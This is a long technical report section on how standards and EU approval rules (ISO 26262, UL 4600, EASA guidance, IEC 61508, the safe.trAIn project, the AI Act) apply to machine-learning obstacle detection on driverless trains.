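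The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 are still current, but both are being revised. National bodies have until early January 2027 to vote on a draft of the new Part 10 of ISO 26262. The last recorded step for Part 1, on vocabulary, was the end of comments on a working draft in March 2026. The successor to ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. That draft covers remote operation that could create a hazard, which would also be relevant to a train that hands over to a remote operator.

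### UL 4600 asks for an argument

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, requires the developer to write a complete safety case and support it with evidence. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), provides long lists of prompts, or topics that the developer has to consider. The standard does not prescribe a sensor, a type of network or a test method.

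A developer might claim that a vehicle detects people in time to stop. Using the prompts, it would consider what happens if the lens is dirty, if the training data leave out some kinds of clothing or if somebody changes the software after approval. For each problem, it would explain how it has reduced the risk and provide evidence. The developer could rely on one very good detector or several poorer ones, as long as the argument is sound.

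UL 4600's flexibility suits a technology that has no agreed method, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor. Two developers could submit well-structured safety cases for systems with very different miss rates, and UL 4600 would not determine which rate is acceptable. Its prompts help people remember known problems, but a developer who answers all of them may still miss a problem that is not on the list.

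The prompts in UL 4600 also come from road traffic. UL wrote the first edition around cars and other light road vehicles, and did not specifically try to provide extensive prompts for other uses. The third edition, published in March 2023, added trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The American National Standards Institute's webstore lists that edition as the most recent. UL expects future product standards to adapt UL 4600 to specialised applications, and railways would need such an adaptation.

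### The case for certifying trains under UL 4600

Haxthausen and colleagues argued in 2022 that an assessor could certify driverless freight trains, metro trains and trams on open networks by using UL 4600 for perception and the existing railway standards for everything else. They considered this infeasible for high-speed passenger trains. They called their analysis a thought experiment, and it rests on five premises.

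1. **Signalling keeps other trains away.** The interlocking still sets the routes and gives each train permission to move, so the detector has to find only unexpected objects.
2. **Only perception needs AI.** A conventional program called the kernel decides when to brake, using fixed rules that engineers can model completely before approval. They can therefore develop it to SIL 4 under the railway standards.
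3. **Perception fails safely.** Each perception function has two independent channels and a voter. If one channel reports a stop signal and the other a proceed signal, the voter chooses stop. If it cannot find a safe answer, it reports a failure to the kernel.
4. **The train has somewhere to retreat to.** If position data become unreliable or an obstacle appears, the train continues automatically at lower performance. If it loses a vital function, a remote operator takes over or a driver boards.
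5. **Obstacle detection works up to 120 km/h.** They found no technology that did so reliably for high-speed trains.

They then worked through UL 4600's section on autonomy, which requires the developer to identify the hazards, describe the operating conditions, and show how each stage from sensor to brake contributes to the hazards and controls them. They identified five hazards: an unseen obstacle, a wrong position, passengers still at the doors, a missed restrictive signal and an undetected fault in the train. When there is an obstacle, the kernel calculates where the train would stop with each type of brake. It uses the service brakes if there is enough room and the emergency brakes if there isn't, and it releases the service brakes if the obstacle goes away. They concluded that the design controls the hazards as long as each chain of functions performs as intended.

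The first two premises are reasonable for main lines, which already have interlockings and SIL 4 train protection. They are much weaker for trams running in streets, because no interlocking keeps cars, cyclists and people crossing off the track. The second premise also does little to address the risk of perception missing a person, because even a perfect kernel will not brake if perception reports a clear track.

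The third premise depends on the channels making independent mistakes. One proposal is to train two networks with different structures on different images. In tests by Gottschalk and colleagues, however, networks trained on separate images still made strongly correlated errors. Pairing a camera with a radar is more plausible, but a supplier would still have to measure how often both miss the same person.

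The fallback makes the train safer but more dependent on people. If both sensors of a pair fail, the train makes an emergency stop and waits for a person to take control. On a remote single-track line, a driver might need an hour to reach it, and no other train could pass in the meantime. The design is therefore useful only if such failures are rare, and the thought experiment includes no estimate of how often they would occur.

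The detector's range must cover the train's stopping distance, which depends on the brakes as well as the speed. Speed alone is therefore a poor way to separate trains that could be certified from trains that could not. The table uses illustrative braking rates and the same camera as the earlier examples, and it leaves out reaction time.

| Vehicle | Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Width of a person in the image |
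|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 km/h | 8 m/s² | 48 m | 37 pixels |
| Metro train | 80 km/h | 1 m/s² | 250 m | 7 pixels |
| Passenger train | 160 km/h | 1 m/s² | 990 m | 1.8 pixels |
| Freight train | 120 km/h | 0.5 m/s² | 1,110 m | 1.6 pixels |
| High-speed train | 300 km/h | 1 m/s² | 3,470 m | 0.5 pixels |

A heavy freight train at 120 km/h may have to detect people from further away than a passenger train at 160 km/h. So even if detection works up to 120 km/h, that does not support certifying freight trains in general. It could support certifying freight trains that are slow or have good brakes, though the case is strongest for metro trains.

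The analysis has two more gaps in scope. Haxthausen and colleagues exclude the function that monitors the train's own condition, because nobody knows how to specify what a driver's experience contributes, yet they list an undetected fault in the train as one of their five hazards. They also assume that normal operation covers all weather, by day and by night. They consider the operating conditions complete because the interlocking sends trains only onto permitted track, but the camera can still encounter fog or low sun there.

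The analysis used only part of UL 4600 in detail and treated its sections on data, testing and tools as out of scope. It is good evidence that a train's safety case could combine the two sets of standards without contradiction. It does not show that a supplier could produce adequate evidence for that safety case, and the paper acknowledges that a real certification would need risk figures.

### EASA's learning assurance

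The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a process called learning assurance for systems that engineers train instead of program. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and up again through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V in the middle for data and training, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps, which would look like this for a network that finds a runway in camera images:

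1. System engineers state what the network has to do, for example find the runway from a certain distance in daylight.
2. The data team collects and labels images that match these requirements, and divides them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. The developers choose measures of performance, candidate types of network and the computers for training.
4. They train candidates and compare them on the validation set until they have one they want to use.
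5. They evaluate that network on the test set, and pass its performance and failures to the safety engineers.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted network's speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. Someone independent checks that the data met the requirements and that the developers used them correctly throughout.
9. System engineers test the complete system against the original requirements.

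Steps 6 and 7 are easy to overlook, but they matter because developers often store a network's weights less precisely on the vehicle so that the network runs faster. With 8-bit numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.0173 becomes 0.0157, a change of about 9%. Most images will give the same result, but some near the decision threshold will not. A supplier that measured a miss rate of 0.8% on its development computer therefore cannot assume the same rate on the train. Cima and colleagues treat preserving performance between the development computer and the train as a fundamental requirement.

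Learning assurance records how the requirements determined the data, how the network was trained on that data and how the network performed. It does not restore traceability from each requirement to particular weights. An assessor can check every step in the record, but still has to judge whether the test images represent real flights.

### EASA's explainability objectives

EASA's concept paper on AI sets objectives for explaining a system to two groups, one of which is the people who develop, approve or investigate it. The applicant has to identify what these people need to understand and choose methods of explaining it. The system also has to monitor whether its inputs stay within the intended operating conditions and record enough data to reconstruct its behaviour after an incident.

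The other group is the people who use the system in flight. The applicant has to decide what to explain to them, in how much detail and when. A pilot deciding whether to abort a landing may have time for a confidence indication but not for a heat map. EASA (2026) says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

These objectives avoid some of the problems of post-hoc explanations, because operating-limit monitors and recorders are useful even if nobody can explain the network's weights. An applicant that relies on heat maps must still show that they are faithful. On a GoA4 train, the objectives for users would apply mainly to remote operators.

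EASA divides AI into three levels according to the role of the human. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it can make decisions or act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A detector that warns a train driver would be Level 1, but one that controls the brakes of a driverless (GoA4) train would be Level 3. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. A railway supplier could use it for driver assistance with little change, but would have to extend it for a driverless train.

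### The landing and traffic-detection projects

EASA developed much of this approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes flight-control software. Their first project, from July 2019 to March 2020, used a camera-based landing guidance system as its example. The project produced the W-shaped process and examined how well a network's performance on test data predicts its performance on new images. The second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a network that detects other aircraft.

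The second project covered the steps the first had left open, including the move from the training computer to the aircraft. It also examined how to detect unfamiliar images, estimate the network's uncertainty and combine its outputs with conventional tracking software, which follows an object from one image to the next. Together, the two projects covered every step of the W, and EASA used the experience in its first guidance for Level 1 systems, in 2021.

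The two projects showed that a developer and a regulator could apply the process to realistic vision systems and agree on what evidence each step should produce, but neither project certified a system. The report's disclaimer rules out any expectation of future approval, and Cima and colleagues list certification exercises among the remaining work. A similar railway project, in which a supplier and a safety authority worked through one detector together, would be a useful first step, but it would not by itself make the detector acceptable.

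EASA also managed MLEAP, a two-year research project on how applicants can meet the objectives, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for practical methods to evaluate data, generalisation and robustness.

### Aviation rules still in preparation

EASA's guidance is not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that would apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA would hold a three-month consultation and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general rules to each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA's list of recent work included NPA 2025-07 and a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, dated 3 June, but not the second proposal.

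The aviation industry is writing its own standard for meeting such rules. A joint committee of America's SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. The standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, covers the development of aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The committee first planned to publish it at the end of 2024, according to Thomas and Conrad. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A railway committee that wanted to adapt ED-324 would therefore have to wait or work from a draft.

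Thomas and Conrad also describe an alternative from aviation called the overarching properties. It lets the developer replace a long list of objectives with an argument that the system has three properties. Intent means the specified behaviour is the behaviour people want. Correctness means the system does what the specification says. Innocuity means anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm.

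For an obstacle detector, this would remove the need to trace requirements to individual weights, but it would not make the evidence easier to find. To show intent, the supplier would have to argue that a set of labelled images defines "obstacle". Innocuity would be even harder to show, because nobody can separate the parts of a network that serve the specification from the parts that do something else.

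### Standards for all industries

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in electronic systems and the basis for standards in other industries. For software, the 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above, but it gives no method for training a neural network. Voting on a third edition of the software part closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists ten significant changes, none of which mentions AI. They include new requirements for development tools and for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change).

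IEC 61508 helps to explain why the safe.trAIn project equated a 1% chance of missing an obstacle with SIL 2, even though that miss rate, with one obstacle every 5,000 hours, gives an hourly failure rate in the SIL 1 band. The railway table contains only hourly rates, but IEC 61508 has a second table for functions needed no more than once a year. There, SIL 2 means a failure probability between 0.1% and 1% each time the function is needed. The project assumed that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so its 1% limit is at the weak end of SIL 2 in the second table. If the supplier also counts wild animals, the train may meet obstacles several times a year, in which case that table no longer applies.

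ISO and IEC published a joint technical report on AI in January 2024, numbered TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three uses, each of which has a railway equivalent:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that decides whether the track is clear
- a conventional safety function that supervises AI, such as a controller that checks the network's path
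- AI that helps engineers develop a safety function, such as a tool that writes door-control code

TR 5469 classifies AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can cover them, and combines these classes with how directly the AI affects safety. A simple model based on known physics may fit existing standards, but a large vision network does not, because it has no complete specification in advance and engineers cannot separate its behaviour into parts to test. For such cases, the report describes how to derive acceptance criteria for each stage of building and running the system. It also warns that a system that keeps learning in service gradually diverges from the version engineers tested.

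A technical report sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot claim to comply with TR 5469. ISO and IEC are turning it into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers the same three uses and includes details on machine learning. DIN says engineers are meant to use the series together with the relevant functional safety standard, so it would supplement railway rules rather than replace them. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

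### Comparing the requirements

The table leaves out ED-324 and TS 22440 because neither has appeared in final form.

| Document | Data | Explanation | Robustness | Architecture | Numerical targets | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No rules for training data | None | Resistance to faults | Detect and handle faults, according to ASIL | Limits on random hardware failures, such as 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D | Repeat the safety work that the change affects |
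| ISO 21448 | Driving scenes that could trigger a failure | None | Performance in difficult conditions | Improve the function or restrict its use | Developer sets them | Watch for new hazards in service |
| PAS 8800 | Quality and completeness | A property the developer may need | A property the developer may need | Control and limit AI errors | Developer sets them | Covers the whole life cycle |
| UL 4600 | Argue that they suit the operating conditions | No set method | Argue that small changes do not cause failures | No set design | Developer sets and defends them | Update the safety case |
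| EASA guidance | Control collection, labelling and representativeness | Suited to the person and situation | Test it | Monitoring and a workable human role | Derived from the aircraft's safety assessment | Control versions and monitor performance |
| TR 5469 | Discusses preparation and coverage | Discusses its uses and limits | Discusses attacks and training methods | Discusses supervision and redundancy | None; explains how to derive criteria | Discusses drift and learning in service |
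| IEC 61508 | No rules for training data | None; requires traceability | Resistance to faults | Redundancy and diagnosis, according to SIL | Failure rates or probabilities for each SIL | Assess the change and repeat tests |

Only the standards written for conventional systems set fixed figures, and engineers using them calculate failure rates mainly for hardware that breaks. The documents written for AI give much better guidance on data, but they leave the acceptable error rate to the developer or to an analysis of the whole vehicle.

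### What could transfer to rail

ISO 21448's distinction between a fault and an insufficient function is the easiest part for railways to adopt, because the method does not depend on roads. Railway engineers are used to asking what happens if a component fails. For a detector, they would also ask which conditions could make it miss someone while everything works, such as low sun, a wet lens, a person lying between the rails or a crowded platform. Each answer could become a class of test scenes, with limits on speed or operating weather if the results are poor.

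The data steps of learning assurance would fit railway development, because EN 50126 already divides a project into phases with checks between them. A supplier could add data requirements when it specifies the detector, and have the data independently checked before the assessor reviews the test results. Railways already write safety cases, so a railway version of UL 4600 would mainly need to add prompts for level crossings, platforms, track work and long braking distances.

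Results from cars transfer much less easily. In the example above, a car has to recognise a person 37 pixels wide, while a passenger train needs to react to one less than two pixels wide. A detector that meets every requirement in PAS 8800 for a city car may never have been trained or tested on labelled people that small. ASILs also do not convert directly to SILs, because they take into account a driver's ability to prevent the accident, and a GoA4 train has no driver.

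A train cannot steer around an obstacle, so detection is more urgent, but the decision is simpler. A self-driving car has to predict whether a cyclist will turn and choose between braking and changing lanes. A train's path is known, so its software only has to decide whether to brake and how hard. Many of UL 4600's prompts about traffic behaviour would therefore not apply, though a supplier would still have to consider people about to step onto the track.

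A train also has a safer fallback than an aircraft when a monitor rejects the network's output. The train can brake, and the signalling protects it from the train behind, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in the air and its pilot needs another way to find the runway. Railways may therefore be able to use a monitor that would be too cautious for an aircraft, as long as false stops are rare enough to run a service. However, stopping can create new hazards, such as when a train halts in a smoky tunnel or strands passengers in the heat, and the supplier has to include these in its analysis.

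Under European rules, the simplest of the three ways to accept a risk is to follow a code of practice. None of these documents can yet serve as one for railway perception, because the railway sector has not recognised them. Thomas and Conrad found no generally accepted set of rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry. A supplier can still use the documents' methods to produce evidence, but it has to justify its safety target with its own risk estimate or by comparison with an accepted system.

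## Assembling the safety case and obtaining approval

Since no recognised code of practice covers learned perception, a supplier has to build its own safety argument and persuade an assessor to accept it. The safe.trAIn project tried this process between January 2022 and March 2025. Its 16 partners included Siemens, several research institutes and the testing organisations TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD. The partners built a prototype that detects people and large objects on the track and wrote an example safety case for it, which the testing organisations then assessed.

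*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß) describes a two-level safety case. The document for the whole system follows EN 50129, with added material on machine learning. It relies on separate safety cases for the learned components, such as the network that finds the track. The partners drew these as trees in Goal Structuring Notation, with a broad claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the end of each branch.

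### The 22 concerns

The trees start from a list of what can go wrong with a learned component. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, call these AI safety concerns, meaning underlying problems specific to AI that may make a system less safe. The project took most of its list from published research and kept the 22 concerns below. The argument is that the component is acceptable if the supplier has sufficiently reduced every concern.

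| Concerns | Evidence | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the operational design domain (ODD) | A documented process for defining and maintaining the ODD | System design |
| Inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient documentation; untrustworthy data source; missing understanding of the data; poor model design choices | Reviews and documents | Data and model development |
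| Inappropriate transparency to stakeholders | Development records and a user manual | Whole life cycle |
| Discriminative data bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient data representation; inappropriate data splitting | Measurements of the data | Data preparation |
| Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness | Training curves, performance and robustness tests, explanations | Training and verification |
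| Integration issues | Established practice for safety-critical software | Software integration |
| AI-related hardware issues; operational data issues | Tests on the train's hardware, on test tracks or in shadow running | System verification and validation |
| Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift | Not demonstrated in safe.trAIn | From data preparation to service |
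| Concept drift | Judged irrelevant to this train | Service |

Zeller and Schnitzer identify methods that could produce the evidence for 17 of the 22, but this does not mean that the prototype passed 17 tests. A railway could know how to measure robustness and still have a detector that fails in rain.

### From a concern to a requirement

A concern such as "inaccurate labels" is too vague to test, so *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) turns such concerns into verifiable requirements. The paper works through three concerns for the track detector, a network that marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the track.

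For labels, the difficulty begins with the word "track". One labeller may mark only the metal rails, while another marks the sleepers and ballast as well. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore set three goals: a sound labelling process, a measurement of how label errors affect the network, and an automatic search for wrong labels. They then attach requirements to each goal:

- The labellers follow a quality-assured guideline and pass a test on it.
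- A human inspector reviews more than *x*% of the labels.
- The developers train the same network twice, once on accurate labels and once on deliberately spoiled ones, and the two versions differ in performance by no more than a set amount.
- A program estimates how reliable each image's labels are, and the developers correct or remove every image below a set score.

Some requirements have no performance threshold. To guard against poor model design choices, for example, the requirement might be that a certain number of independent experts have approved the reasons for the design.

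If the network fails a requirement, the developers improve it and measure again. Meller and colleagues describe a development process, safe MLOps (machine learning operations), that combines the phases of EN 50126 with the steps for preparing data and training a network. Whenever somebody changes the network or its data, software automatically repeats the tests and updates the affected parts of the safety case. The project tried this on the track detector and on part of the software that combines sensor data.

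Measurements can be automated, but not the judgements based on them. Zeller and Schnitzer give the example of QI², a tool that draws three-dimensional histograms of how a dataset's inputs relate to its labels. The tool can run unattended, but a specialist still has to decide whether the histograms show a problem.

### One branch of the argument

The branch below runs from the main safety claim to a single test. Its lower levels follow Schnitzer and colleagues, but the threshold and the result are invented.

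1. The train detects obstacles in its path in time to react.
2. To do this, it has to know where its path is, so the track detector must mark the track correctly.
3. The track detector must remain good enough in every condition the ODD allows, so the supplier has to deal with the concern "lack of robustness".
4. One of these conditions is water droplets on the lens.
5. On test images with droplets, the detector's overlap score must be at least 0.95.
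6. The developers add artificial droplets to real images, run the detector and measure a score of 0.96, so it meets the requirement.

The overlap score, called intersection over union (IoU), compares the pixels that the detector marked with those in the correct label:

IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area

An assessor can follow this branch in both directions, which is an improvement on an untraceable network. But the threshold in step 5 is less strict than it sounds. If a level camera is 2.5 metres above straight, flat track, with a 30-degree field of view and an image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, the area between the rails covers about 84,000 pixels. Only about 260 of those are more than 300 metres away. A detector that marked the nearer track perfectly and nothing beyond 300 metres would score 0.997.

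A detector that lost the track beyond 75 metres would still score 0.951 and pass. A train braking at 1 m/s² can stop within 75 metres only if it is travelling at about 44 km/h or less. The result in step 6 therefore supports the claim in step 1 only for slow trains. The supplier could avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each range of distances.

Another weakness of step 6 is that artificial droplets may not affect the network in the same way as real ones, as Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge. The robustness evidence is therefore subject to the concern about synthetic data that safe.trAIn could not resolve.

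### The concerns that safe.trAIn could not resolve

Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that sufficiently demonstrated that a gap between synthetic and real data was harmless, and the project did not demonstrate this either. This affected much of the testing because the partners used synthetic images to supplement their recordings of real approaches to dummy people and cars at a freight railway's site in Berlin-Spandau.

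A supplier needs a method for finding corner cases, which are unusual situations within the ODD, and then has to show that the network handles them. Without such a method, the supplier cannot say how many cases it has missed. The train also needs a reliable out-of-distribution monitor in service.

Zeller and Schnitzer say the project did not address the concern about uncertainty. However, the prototype's software combined the uncertainties of several detectors to decide where an object was and whether it existed. The accuracy of the combined figure depends on the accuracy of the individual ones. If two independent detectors each report a person with 95% confidence, and a person and an empty track were equally likely beforehand, the combined confidence is 99.7%. If each detector's 95% should really be 70%, the correct combined figure is about 84%.

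Data drift occurs when conditions in service gradually diverge from those in the training data. A monitor would have to detect this, and any resulting loss of performance, while the train is running. Detection methods exist, but nobody had applied them to the safe.trAIn detector.

Concept drift means that the right answer changes over time. The project dismissed this concern because people will not evolve during the life of a train. That is reasonable for detecting people but less convincing for large objects, because the vehicles that get stuck on level crossings may look quite different in 30 years.

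### What the assessors found

Meller and colleagues report that the assessment found the approach plausible and comprehensible, with the caveat that the prototype was at an early stage. The assessors' reports are more critical. In the TÜV Rheinland report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, Röhrig (2025) calls the method promising but the safety case unconvincing in many respects.

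He would need better reasons for the acceptance criteria and thresholds. He would also need more tests, with evidence that they are representative and statistically significant. He also found that the value of heat maps depended heavily on who interpreted them. It was unclear whether combining the detectors gave better results than using them individually. The project had considered separate detection paths that work in different ways, but had not implemented them.

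Nobody had examined the training tools. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* explains that this matters more than in ordinary software development because the tools create the network's behaviour from examples, and their errors are harder to find in the finished product. Röhrig wants future safety cases to include evidence that these tools are suitable.

TÜV NORD adds that the prototype did not reach its required detection range of 600 metres. A train braking at 1 m/s² can stop within 600 metres from about 125 km/h, ignoring reaction time. So even a detector that met the requirement would not give a train with those brakes enough distance to stop from 160 km/h.

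The assessors also had to change the form of the safety case. Under EN 50129, one section of the technical report shows that the equipment works correctly, and the next deals with the effects of faults. Neither section suits a trained network with a dangerous weakness that tests have revealed but developers cannot remove. Retraining might fix the weakness but create others. The partners therefore added a "Section 2½" for such weaknesses and for other uncertainties in the network's behaviour.

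This addition makes the safety case more transparent, but the supplier must still justify any known weakness. If the detector misses people in dark coats at dusk, for example, the supplier has to show that such encounters are rare enough or that something else protects those people.

Röhrig reports that assessment also changes, becoming less a check against rules and more an expert judgement about one particular use. A second assessor could reasonably reach a different verdict, and a supplier cannot simply transfer an accepted argument to another train. Heusinger, Serifsoy and colleagues (2026) report in *VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn* that the project produced SPEC 99004 on the ODD and a specification of AI terminology for railways. These help with a smaller part of the problem by giving suppliers and assessors a shared vocabulary.

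### Can the list be complete, and who sets the thresholds?

Zeller and Schnitzer do not claim that their list is complete, and advise suppliers to add concerns that arise from a particular use. They compare it to the lists that engineers already use to identify hazards. The comparison is fair because engineers cannot prove that an ordinary hazard analysis is complete either. But railways have had far longer to study failures in signalling equipment than in machine-learning perception.

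A railway could test the list against misses from trials. Suppose specialists examine 299 misses and trace each one to a listed concern. If the misses are representative, the railway can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% have a cause outside the list. However, some of the concerns, such as "unreliability in corner cases", are so broad that almost any miss could fit them. The test would be informative only if the specialists had to name a cause precise enough for engineers to reproduce the miss.

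The narrower claims can also be incomplete. A system that is robust to rain, dust and poor light may not be robust in general. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that information can be lost each time a claim is divided, and they propose a further search for unknown weaknesses. They exclude deliberate attacks on the images because the project's risk analysis rated them extremely unlikely. An assessor might want to reconsider that exclusion for trains that pass places where anyone could put up a poster designed to mislead the system.

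Even a complete list of concerns would not replace the limit on missed obstacles. Schnitzer and colleagues state that addressing the concerns does not give an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. A supplier could meet every requirement on labels, robustness and documentation with a detector that misses 3% of people, so it still has to test the detector directly against the 1% target.

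Thresholds are the weakest part of the method. Schnitzer and colleagues want safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts to set them together, before anyone sees the results. They concede that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because the threshold's effect on the whole train may be unclear. The method does not provide a way to convert a 1% limit on missed people into an overlap score for the track detector.

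The safe.trAIn project left this largely undone. Fraunhofer, the research organisation that led the work on measurement methods, reports that the partners judged the methods' contribution to the safety case only qualitatively, because they had not defined thresholds. Fraunhofer also drafted a proposal for a specification on how to choose measures for safety-critical AI, but the partners dropped it for lack of resources. Until such a specification exists, the supplier proposes the numbers and the assessor decides whether to accept them.

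### Authorising the train

A convincing safety case is only one part of the application to run a train. Under the rail interoperability directive, (EU) 2016/797, a manufacturer or operator needs an authorisation before it can place a vehicle on the market. The European Union Agency for Railways grants it if the vehicle will run in more than one member state. For a vehicle that stays in one country, the applicant can choose the national safety authority instead. The authority must decide within four months of receiving all the relevant information.

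Different bodies check different parts of the application.

| Body | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Notified body | Conformity with the EU's technical specifications for interoperability |
| Designated body | Conformity with national rules |
| Assessment body | Whether the applicant has managed the risks properly under the common safety method |

For learned perception, most of the burden falls on the assessment body. The EU's specifications cover automatic driving only up to GoA2, where a driver still watches the track, so they contain no requirements for a driverless train's obstacle detector. Where neither the specifications nor national rules address safety, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/545 requires the applicant to use the common safety method's risk process.

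The applicant, whom the common safety method calls the proposer, identifies the hazards and chooses how to show that each risk is acceptable. The assessment body then writes a report judging whether the proposer followed the process correctly and whether the results are suitable, but it does not repeat the proposer's work. It must be accredited or officially recognized, and it must not have taken part in designing, building or operating the system. These conditions are stricter than those for the software assessor under EN 50716, who may work for the supplier.

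The proposer then declares that it has brought all identified hazards and their risks under control, so it remains responsible for the detector even if the assessment body's report is favourable. Even after the vehicle is authorised, the train operator needs its own safety certificate and has to check that the vehicle suits the route. For a train with learned perception, that check should include whether the line lies within the ODD.

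### Retraining an approved network

Once the detector is in service, the supplier may retrain it to find more people at night. Under the safe MLOps process, this change goes through the whole set of checks again. The law also requires a decision on whether the change is significant for safety and whether the vehicle needs a new authorisation.

For a change that affects safety, Regulation 402/2013 gives the proposer six criteria for judging significance. The last column applies them to this example.

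| Criterion | Retrained obstacle detector |
|---|---|
| Credible worst consequence of a failure | The train hits a person, and on most open track no other equipment would prevent it |
| Novelty | High, because railways have little experience with learned perception |
| Complexity | High, because retraining may change every parameter |
| Ability to monitor the change in service | Poor, because a detector that misses someone records nothing unusual |
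| Ability to reverse the change | Good, because engineers can reload the old parameters |
| Effect together with earlier minor changes | Grows with each retraining |

Most of these answers suggest a significant change, which requires the full risk process and a new report from the assessment body. A supplier that considered the change minor would have to record its reasons. The criterion on earlier changes prevents the supplier from splitting a large change into small ones and assessing each in isolation.

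The directive requires a new vehicle authorisation if, among other things, a change may adversely affect the vehicle's overall safety level. An engineer can often rule this out for conventional software by inspecting the altered lines, but the supplier of a retrained network has to rule it out by testing, even if the retraining was meant to make the train safer.

A useful test is to run the old and new versions on recorded encounters and count the people whom only the new version misses. This is cheaper than staging the encounters again, and it is possible because the camera images do not depend on which network processes them. To show with 95% confidence that such misses occur in at most 0.1% of encounters, the supplier needs 2,995 recordings without one. It also has to keep adding new recordings, because if developers use the same ones to correct every version, the network may become good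 at detecting people in those recordings but not on the railway.

If the tests support the claim that safety has not declined, the supplier may be able to update the technical file without a new authorisation, though it may still need new checks by the bodies that verified the original design. If the tests leave doubt, a new authorisation may take up to four months after a complete application. A supplier could not retrain monthly on that schedule. It would make more sense to freeze the network, record problems found in service and release a new version perhaps once a year. If the detector shows a dangerous weakness in the meantime, the railway can lower the speed limit or put a driver back on the train.

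### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The rail interoperability directive is one of those laws. A neural network that determines whether a driverless train brakes for a person therefore counts as high-risk.

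Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems nevertheless do not apply to it directly. Annex I of the Act divides the product laws into two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts and toys, the supplier must meet the Act's requirements. The rail directive is in Section B, with the laws on cars, aircraft and ships' equipment. Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from almost all of the Act because these industries already have their own approval systems.

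The requirements are meant to apply to trains through railway law instead. Article 106 of the Act adds a paragraph to the rail directive that requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical specifications concerning AI safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, event logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Until the Commission writes such specifications, suppliers work under the existing railway rules, including those on change control. The Act's rule on reassessing a substantially modified system therefore does not bind the supplier of a retrained detector.

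The phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission some freedom, which it will need when it adapts the rules on human oversight to railways. The Act expects people to be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, but a remote operator has little chance of correcting a missed obstacle in time on a driverless train at 160 km/h. For railways, the requirement might focus on people's ability to stop the train, restrict its speed or withdraw a faulty version of the system from service.

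The rail directive does not cover metros and trams, so an obstacle detector on a metro does not become high-risk through it. The Act also lists high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, but that list names road traffic and not railways. The same detector could therefore be high-risk on a regional train but not on a metro, although missing a person would be just as serious.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which on this point deals mainly with timing. The Commission proposed postponing the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products from the Act's original date of August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest, and left the rail directive in Section B. The start date matters less to a train manufacturer than to a lift manufacturer, because the detailed requirements for trains depend on future railway specifications.

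For the rail industry, technical standards are the more immediate concern. Siemens Mobility sees growing demand for driverless regional trains, partly because several thousand drivers are due to retire. Meller and colleagues list among the obstacles a lack of standards, established processes and assessment rules for AI-based perception. DIN cites this gap as the reason for the project's work on new specifications. Siemens Mobility has taken its proposals for a safe architecture to the European standards bodies. Röhrig, however, thinks the current software standard has strengthened the railways' reservations about machine learning.

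### What was running in 2026

In September 2026, the AutomatedTrain project demonstrated driverless running in Germany. The train carried no passengers, was limited to 40 km/h, and ran under the supervision of the European Train Control System (ETCS), a form of automatic train protection. At 40 km/h, a train braking at 1 m/s² stops in about 62 metres, so detecting obstacles in time is much easier than on a fast regional train.

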